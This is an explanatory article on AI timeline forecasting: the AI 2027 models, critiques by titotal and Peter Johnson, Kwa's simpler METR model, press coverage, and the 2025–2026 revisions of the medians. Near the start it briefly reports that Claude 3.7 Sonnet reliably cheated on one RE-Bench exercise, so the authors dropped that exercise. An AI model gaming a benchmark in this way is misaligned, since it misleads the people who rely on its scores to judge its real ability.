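The April 2025 model begins with RE-Bench, a set of seven METR exercises that resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of them, dropping one because an AI could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. People who had eight hours for each exercise got a median score of 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best.

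Lifland and Jurkovic counted RE-Bench as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. To predict when AI would reach that score, they took the record scores over time and fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling was unknown, so they assumed it was around 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

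An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch's forecasters made their own estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
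| Time horizon | Projects that take humans about a month, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
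| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the other gaps missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The estimates for the time-horizon and cost gaps draw on measured trends, while the others are much rougher. For the time horizon, Lifland estimated that an AI saturating RE-Bench could complete tasks of about 2.5 hours with 80% reliability, and would have to handle tasks of at least two weeks to close the gap. That is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at a median of three months each. The full simulation gave 18 months. For the feedback gap, he multiplied three rough ranges with the help of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. In a December 2025 note, he said he had reasoned wrongly about cost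 and speed. The correct method would have given about 8 months from one of his sources and 23 from the other, rather than the 6.9 he had used.

The simulation starts from the date of saturation and adds up the gaps. It samples gap sizes that are positively correlated, because if one skill is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. It speeds up progress to account for AI's help, and slows the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may struggle to keep increasing their spending. Lifland's median was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2044.

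The shape of the time-horizon trend matters less here, because the trend accounts for only part of the progress needed to reach a superhuman coder. But most of the other gaps involve skills that no AI had yet shown, and no existing benchmark could test the estimates.

### FutureSearch's longer forecast

FutureSearch used the same model and got a median of 2032. Its forecasters expected the time-horizon gap to close faster than Lifland or Jurkovic did, but they expected the other six gaps to take longer. Their medians for those six add up to about 62 months, compared with about 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic.

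They thought an AI might need to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes, and that companies might have to create artificial training data that complex, which could be very difficult. They also doubted that AI would soon plan well without immediate, easily obtained feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores at least 25 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. In a real company, an AI would have to work out what dozens of colleagues wanted, often from unclear and changing instructions.

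FutureSearch's overall forecast was a year later still, at 2033. Its forecasters explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or a leading company might stumble. They also expected companies not to follow the commercial strategy that drives the AI 2027 story, which is to give superhuman coders full priority. They added that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and Lifland had moved his own overall forecast later for a similar reason. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the company's forecast only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031, although it described several of the scenario's predictions as scarily close to reality.

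FutureSearch's dissent shows that the model's structure did little to determine the forecast. Three sets of forecasters used the same list of gaps, and their medians ranged from 2027 to 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic put all three distributions in the graph at the top of the supplement, so readers could see this spread from the start.

### Peter Johnson's corrections

AI Futures Project offered to pay people who found mistakes in its work. Peter Johnson suggested or inspired all of the changes that Lifland made to the two models in May 2025, a month after publication. The largest change concerned how AI speeds up research, and two others concerned the shape of the time-horizon trend.

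In the April version, each run of the simulation had a fixed chance of using shrinking doublings from the beginning. In May, Lifland gave them a 25% chance at the start and a growing chance as the horizon got longer, because the argument about general skills is stronger for long tasks. This delayed the time-horizon model's median by five months, and adding uncertainty about the rate of shrinkage delayed it by another month. Altogether, the May changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

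### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, mostly of the April time-horizon model. AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and point by point in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project rejected most of the criticisms but accepted several, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

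titotal argued that Lifland and Jurkovic had given far too much weight to superexponential growth, and that the recent speed-up in METR's data was probably a blip or a new, faster exponential trend. AI Futures Project conceded that its thinking had been underdeveloped and that the recent data were weak evidence. It also withdrew an argument from a footnote, about companies releasing models sooner after training them. But it concluded that 45% had been too low. By August 2026, Lifland gave superexponential growth 90%.

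Lifland's case for faster-than-exponential growth now rests mainly on an argument that METR had also made. METR measures a task's length by how long humans take to do it. An AI that succeeded at 80% or more of human tasks at every length would therefore have an infinite 80% horizon, even if there were still many problems it couldn't solve. If people can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted that horizons would ever become infinite under METR's definition. By December, Lifland thought it substantially more likely than not that they would.

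This is a good argument that the trend will eventually bend upward, but it does not show when. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly superhuman. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this possibility but thought an earlier, more gradual bend was more likely. Lifland told AXRP that if he is right, AI success rates should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and that this did not seem to be happening yet.

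Lifland also tested the 10% figure against his own intuitions, without first checking their implications for the model. He compared the difficulty of going from one hour to four hours, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years. His answers implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. By these estimates, the curve was too steep for short tasks and too shallow for long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that was both simple and better, so he kept the same type of curve for the December 2025 model, with a median reduction of 8%. He did not regard his intuitions as strong evidence, though he said there was little else to go on.

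titotal also noticed that the starting horizon hardly affects when a superexponential curve becomes infinite. In the formula above, the limit is the first doubling time divided by 0.1, whatever the horizon is at the start. If AI had begun with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need almost 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's ten years. Constant doublings would take over 13 years longer. Shrinking doublings would take only about eight months longer.

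AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under the argument for shrinking doublings, the speed of progress depends on what AI can already do, so the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon should be the same whatever the starting horizon. On that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double its horizon once and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection, but it makes the date depend heavily on the current doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, neither of which could be estimated precisely from METR's data. titotal also wanted the simulation to include uncertainty about the starting horizon, but AI Futures Project expected this to make little difference.

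AI Futures Project had a weaker defence of its published graph. AI 2027 included a chart of METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander later added new results to the chart and presented them as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to call. titotal pointed out that the curve did not come from the model. The caption described doublings that each got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. AI Futures Project agreed that it should have plotted a real run of the simulation or labelled the curve more clearly. It then found that a bug had prevented the curve from following even the 15% rule. The graph also wrongly placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

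The authors apologised and replaced the graph, but maintained that the mistake had understated their case. A typical run of the model had lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so the new results would have looked better against a typical run. That seems right. But as they also said, the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and only weak evidence about whether the doublings were getting shorter.

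The RE-Bench part of the benchmarks-and-gaps model fared worst under criticism. The supplement explained at length a logistic curve for predicting when the benchmark would saturate, but the simulation instead used each forecaster's personal estimate of that date. The curve gave a date in 2026, while Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal thought that presenting the unused curve made the forecast look more dependent on data than it was. Lifland and Jurkovic had published their estimates next to the curve, and AI Futures Project defended adjusting a trend by judgement but accepted that the explanation had been unclear.

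titotal also found that the model shortened the doubling time after saturation even in runs that were supposed to have constant doublings. AI Futures Project agreed that this was not ideal, and basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose. It blamed time pressure, and left the step out of its December model.

All the fixes that Johnson and titotal prompted, and a few small ones by the team, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project called the change substantial but normal for such a young field, and pointed out that 30% is still a serious possibility.

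The two sides agreed that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different dates, but they disagreed about what to do with a model based on one of these curves. titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or a good record against existing data, and declined to offer an alternative forecast. Lifland replied that people have to make some assumption about AI. Someone who goes to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for benefits spread over a career, and ignoring AI when making that choice amounts to assuming that it will not disrupt the career soon. He thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone.

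On AXRP, Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately fit the same data so that the horizon became infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters found a trend and agreed on how to extend it. He said METR's trend came closer to this than any earlier one, but by then METR's tasks had become almost too easy for AI.

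## Why the medians moved later in 2025

In the nine months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI later by about two and a half years, and Lifland moved his later by about three and a half. Problems they found in their own forecasting model contributed more to these changes than what AI systems did in 2025. Both then moved their medians earlier during 2026.

### AGI medians from April 2025 to January 2026

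AI Futures Project published a history of both authors' medians in January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (Forecasts when AI 2027 came out) |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the April model, and evidence of "downlift" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
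| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were running behind the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, adjusted by judgement |

When an author gave only a year, AI Futures Project treated it as the middle of that year. So Lifland's last change, from "2035" to "January 2035", is probably the same view stated more precisely.

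Downlift, the opposite of uplift, is when AI tools make programmers slower. It mattered to Lifland because the April model relied on AI speeding up research well before it could replace any researchers. A METR experiment had also found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them, which cast doubt on the large speed-ups that AI companies' staff reported.

Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's argument, though not with his exact numbers. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, in which case AI might have had an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks by August. Companies spent far more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump in capabilities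 followed.

AI still improved faster in 2025 than its historical rate. Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. That is almost exactly the four and a half months that Lifland had assumed in April. But the sharp acceleration that the shortest timelines required had not appeared.

The changes also look smaller next to Lifland's and Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year, so his revisions in 2025 returned it to where it had been about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 imply a median of around 2070, and by late 2020 he gave an even chance that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030.

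### Coding milestones and most likely years

The first two rows below refer to different milestones, the superhuman coder (SC) and the easier automated coder (AC), so comparing the rows does not show how far either author's median moved.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| SC, median in April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| AC, median in January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| AGI, most likely year in April 2025 | 2027 | About 2027 |
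| AGI, most likely year in early 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | 2028 or 2029 |

With Lifland's settings, the new model put SC at the end of 2031, about a year after AC. If the same gap applied to his overall forecast, his SC median would have moved about three years, from 2030 to 2033, rather than the two years or less the table seems to show.

The most likely years moved by only one or two years. Lifland gave them in an AXRP interview published in August 2026, though he was quoting the January forecasts. He recalled that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland gave AC roughly a 20% chance of arriving by then, and a 25% chance of arriving after the late 2030s or 2040.

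Medians can move more than modes because the later years hold so much of the probability. Lifland expects AI companies to run short of money, chips and recruits if AI has not automated a good deal of work by about 2030. They cannot keep multiplying their computing power and research staff at recent rates for another decade. Once that growth slows, an advance that would have taken one more year might take three or four. A forecaster who becomes slightly less confident about the 2020s therefore has to move probability into a period of slower progress, which makes the median much later.

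Skewed distributions also make it hard to infer the time between milestones from their medians. Lifland's medians for AC and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, because the time to AC and the time from AC to TED-AI both have a long tail of slow outcomes.

### The AI Futures Model in three stages

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025. The April forecasts had used one method to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive and another to estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The new model covers the whole period with one set of formulas, which behave differently once AI can do more of the work of AI development.

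The first stage ends when AI automates coding. As in April, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend, but they related it to effective compute rather than calendar time. They estimated what time horizon an automated coder would need and how much effective compute would produce it. They then simulated how quickly a leading company would accumulate that much, given its chips, staff and help from AI. The company gets there later if investment slows, even if each unit of effective compute still extends the time horizon as much as before, and sooner if AI speeds up its research.

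The second stage, automating research taste, ends with a superhuman AI researcher whose taste matches the best human's. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster in the model, because the supply of chips still limits experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the first automated coder's taste is, and how quickly taste improves after that.

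In the third stage, AI does all the research on AI. A better system makes research more productive, which leads to a still better system. This software feedback loop can continue until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher within months. In others, the loop gradually stops and further progress requires more chips.

### M and beta

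The strength of the feedback loop depends mainly on two numbers, which are defined in terms of three quantities. Research effort is the amount of useful research a company does at a given moment, counting both how many experiments it runs and how well it chooses them. Research stock is all the effort the company has accumulated so far. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from each unit of training compute.

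- M is the number of orders of magnitude of research effort that a company gains for each order of magnitude of software efficiency.
- Beta (β) is the number of orders of magnitude of accumulated research that it needs for each order of magnitude of software efficiency.

A high M means that better AI improves research a great deal, and a high beta means that new ideas quickly become harder to find. Lifland told AXRP that progress accelerates by itself when M is greater than beta.

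The reason is a race between supply and demand. Each tenfold gain in efficiency requires 10^β times as much new research as the previous tenfold gain. By then, the company also does research 10^M times as fast. The time needed is therefore multiplied by

10^β ÷ 10^M = 10^(β − M).

Two hypothetical companies each need a year for their first tenfold gain. Beta is 1 for both, so each new tenfold gain requires ten times as much research as the last.

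| | M = 1.3, above beta | M = 0.7, below beta |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in research effort per gain | About 20 times | About 5 times |
| First tenfold gain | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 96 months |

The first company does ten times as much research at twenty times the rate, so each gain takes half as long as the one before. Its total time never exceeds two years, however many gains it makes. A real company would reach the limits of intelligence. The second company does ten times as much research at only five times the rate, so each gain takes twice as long as the one before. If M were also 1, each gain would take a year and growth would be exponential.

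These examples hold chips and coding ability fixed, so only better research taste can speed up progress. The first case, which AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, does not happen with Lifland's median settings. A footnote gives the calculation as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which corresponds to a beta of 0.315 and an M of 0.248. With those values, a company has to make its software about 16 times as efficient to double its research effort. Each doubling of research effort then requires 2.4 times as much research as the previous one, but the company does that research only twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 20% longer. In the April takeoff model, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the one before.

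The settings are uncertain enough that each doubling still took less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In 17%, the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the April model.

To estimate M, Lifland and his colleagues surveyed people about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones. They also looked at how quickly AI had moved from median to top human performance in other fields, and assumed that research taste would improve in a similar way. They chose beta by running the model over past years, starting in about 2012 or 2015, and finding a value that fitted the progress that had occurred.

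Beta is based on at least some historical data, but M depends on a comparison with other skills. Lifland said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. AI Futures Project traced most of the difference between its April takeoff forecast and the new one to this rate. The new estimate is still far from a measurement, but it is probably better than the old one, which the project had worked out backwards from a guess about how long humans would need for the first step.

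### Mistaking uplift for speed

Beta also helps explain the most important error in the April timelines model. If AI gave an uplift of 2, the model doubled the speed of software progress and kept it doubled. Lifland told AXRP that this was wrong because it ignored diminishing returns.

Suppose a company has done ten years of research at a steady rate, and each doubling of software efficiency requires it to double its accumulated research. Humans alone would need ten more years for the next doubling. With an AI uplift of 2, they would need five. The doubling after that requires twenty years' worth of research, which takes ten years with the same AI. The uplift is still 2, because humans without AI would now need twenty years, but progress is no faster than before AI arrived. In the April model, every doubling would have taken five years.

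This example uses a beta of 1, which probably overstates the effect. With a beta of 0.315, each doubling of efficiency requires only about 24% more research than the last. Growing staff and computing power can offset some of that increase, but the April model didn't include any loss.

Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI with a million-fold uplift. It would transform research if a company had it today, but would produce very little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible, because almost nothing would be left to discover. Uplift compares research with and without AI at the same point, but the April model had used it to compare different points.

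The April takeoff forecast avoided this mistake, because its estimates of human research time for each step already allowed for later discoveries being harder.

A second problem made the first one worse. The April model assumed that, between the AI systems of 2025 and a superhuman coder, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied research speed by the same factor. With almost no speed-up at the start and Lifland's 8.5-fold speed-up for a superhuman coder, research would already be almost three times as fast at the halfway point. The new model gives these intermediate systems much less uplift. A bug caused about half of the difference, and the forecasters attributed the rest to having chosen an optimistic formula.

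### Where the three to five years came from

AI Futures Project compared the new model with the April time-horizon model, using Lifland's median settings in both. In the April model, a superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. In the new model, it arrived in December 2031, almost five years after the first date and 3.25 years after the second.

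The authors broke down the five-year gap, because the new model's median settings also have time horizons growing faster than exponentially.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments, as well as labour | 1 year |

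Only part of the second row reflects evidence from 2025. About 0.6 years of it comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's median settings had predicted. Even that may overstate the shortfall, because the comparison left out 50% time horizons, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The slower growth in computing power and staff is a forecast about later years. AI Futures Project said that improvements in its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

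The December model also added less than the full five years. The fixes that Peter Johnson and titotal prompted had already moved the April model's median to November 2029, and the December model's median was a little under three years later.

This is a mixed result for the team's credibility. The two-year error was large, and the team found it only after publishing a prominent scenario. But Lifland had adjusted his own median for a superhuman coder to 2030, and he wrote in December that this now looked closer to right than the model's date.

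### What the authors added by judgement

In December, Lifland also moved the new model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032. His 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085. He still expected unknown mistakes, though fewer than before because the team had tested this model more thoroughly. He also thought that a shortage of good training data, which the model did not represent separately, might slow progress.

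Kokotajlo still intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave. He found it hard to believe that AC was more than five years away, given how much AI had improved at programming in the previous year. He expected roughly the events of AI 2027, spread over a year or two longer and without one company so far ahead. But he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and adopted the model's median, which moved his own later. He widened the model's range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of dramatic events by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

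Kokotajlo thought time horizons had been growing faster since 2024 because companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and that they would soon be unable to increase that spending at the same rate. He considered this more likely than the start of the upward bend expected under a superexponential trend. Other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody expected those to be superexponential. If he was right, progress would slow down again in the next year or two. He had some private information that pointed the other way, and said he would probably shorten his timelines once he knew more.

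As a rough check, Kokotajlo extrapolated AI revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and the total was growing about 4.1 times annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation is weak evidence because no industry has ever grown that fast for so long, but it gave a similar date by a completely different method.

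### A slower takeoff

The new model's median takeoff was longer than the year or so in the April forecast, mainly because of its lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the April median.

The new model also made very slow takeoffs less likely. The April forecast held the company's chips fixed, so progress could stall for decades if better software alone could not keep the feedback loop going. In the new model, the company keeps acquiring chips, so it can reach superintelligence even if each software gain takes longer than the last.

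Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow, mostly because the model left out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. He raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He later told AXRP his median was about two years, with a 20% chance of ten years or more.

In the model, early automation and fast takeoff tend to go together. Of the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a feedback loop stronger than the median one in the April forecast, about twice the share in all simulations. Some of this connection comes from an assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo was unsure about the connection, because companies will have accumulated far more chips if automation comes later, and he thought this might make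 the takeoff extremely fast.

### METR's model with eight parameters

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa tested how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity a forecast needs. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and he built it in about 15 hours.

Kwa's main objection was that the AI Futures Model depends too heavily on how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter accurately.

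Kokotajlo had found a milder version of the same problem in December. When he replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept his other settings, his AC forecast moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast moved back to 2030. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed disagreement over this trend among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method.

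Kwa's model tracks the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, written *f*, instead of time horizons. Humans do the rest. Kwa applied Amdahl's law as if AI's share took no time, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, which is 100 times when AI does 99% of the tasks. He assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, which makes research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive.

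The fraction of research tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa's range implies that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the middle of that range, going from 50% to 99% takes roughly 500,000 times as much. Kwa assumed that software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. At that rate, a 500,000-fold increase takes about five years. Starting from somewhat under 50% in January 2026, AI would reach 99% around late 2031. Kwa's simulations, which also account for AI speeding up research and for slower growth in inputs after 2029, gave a median in 2032.

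Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions. In his model, progress never becomes superexponential, AI never automates every task, and extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for slow work on the others. Research output still grew by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

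Kwa's result shows that a forecast of the early 2030s did not require superexponential time horizons or an elaborate account of research taste. But it is not independent confirmation, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his inputs from other forecasts and from colleagues. He also did not think he could test his model on earlier data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. He gave beta a range of 0.3 to 1, which puts the AI Futures Project's apparent value of 0.315 close to the most favourable end. His model cannot predict how quickly superintelligence would follow, because it does not represent research taste separately.

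### What the newspapers compared

News coverage of the December model made the authors' change of mind look much larger than it was. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The article measured the delay from 2027, even though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some co-authors had longer timelines.

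Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027 and now forecast superintelligence for 2034. But in the scenario, OpenBrain has only just automated its coding by April 2027.

In its response, AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error and named the outlets that made each. It also included a Washington Post article, "The world has a few more years".

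| Outlet | Implied that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Compared the old mode with the new model's output | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| The Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inc. | Yes | | |

Inc. probably belongs in the last column too, since it attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo. The Washington Post used the right person's forecast, since Kokotajlo had posted the new medians himself, but it also compared those medians with the old mode.

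Using Lifland's settings instead of Kokotajlo's also added years to the apparent delay, because Lifland's overall median for AGI in January 2026 was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. A reader who compared Inc.'s two dates would conclude that Kokotajlo had pushed back his superintelligence forecast by seven years in nine months, when his own AGI median had moved by about two and a half years.

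The reports were right about the direction of the change. Kokotajlo had said publicly in November that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The model's website had labelled its default graphs as using Lifland's settings. Lifland told AXRP that he had used his own settings because he was the model's first author, but journalists assumed they were those of Kokotajlo, who is better known. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

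## Why the medians moved earlier again in 2026

In April, August and November 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. It made the first two changes mainly because AI coding tools had improved faster than it expected. The third followed an investigation inside Anthropic that suggested AI was already speeding up AI research far more than the group's model had predicted.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
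|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder (AC), median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks in the table, because SAR is a harder milestone than AC. In August, Lifland gave AI an even chance of replacing a company's programmers by January 2030. Three months later, he thought AI would probably be able to replace the company's researchers too during 2027.

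### How 2025 compared with the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began the year by checking the scenario's predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out, and the scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, until October, so by this measure reality moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

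Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve the authors originally published. The best mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. Most qualitative predictions were on pace. The scenario predicted that AI agents would change programmers' work but struggle to find users as personal assistants, which is roughly what happened.

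Averaging the scores by category gave between 58% and 66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse guide.

Software R&D uplift scored only 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had concluded that AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had once thought, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. This score matters more than most of the others because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. Benchmark scores and data centre construction could have kept pace for years without that happening. The 65% therefore showed that the scenario's background was coming true somewhat slowly, but it was little evidence of whether AI had started to speed up research as the scenario describes.

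The 65% figure also gives a forecast for the scenario's takeoff. AI 2027 was published 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they adjusted the forecast to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

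By July, new data had raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the authors estimated it at 70–90%. At 80%, by the simple calculation, the takeoff would start in mid-2027 and end in autumn 2028.

### April: faster time horizons

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four causes for the April change:

- METR had released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than version 1.0.
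- The authors added results for new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), which continued the fast trend seen since 2024.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one.

A rough estimate of the effect of the last two changes assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Ten doublings then take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one, a saving of 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The savings are smaller in the full model, where successive doublings get shorter. The new doubling time came from measurements, while the lower requirement was a judgement about one impressive model.

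Evidence from outside METR also supported earlier medians. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies kept telling Kokotajlo and colleagues that automated AI research would come even sooner than the group thought. The group gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers expected automation later.

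Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about a year and a half earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median later by two and a half years. The 2026 shift reversed more than half of that delay, but less than half of Lifland's.

### August: extrapolating uplift

The April forecast still depended on the disputed time-horizon trend. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at these companies work.

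They published a simple version of the uplift method with three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for AC. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, or 4.25 × 5 = 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives a sense of how uncertain this is.

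| Input changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.2 | Early 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

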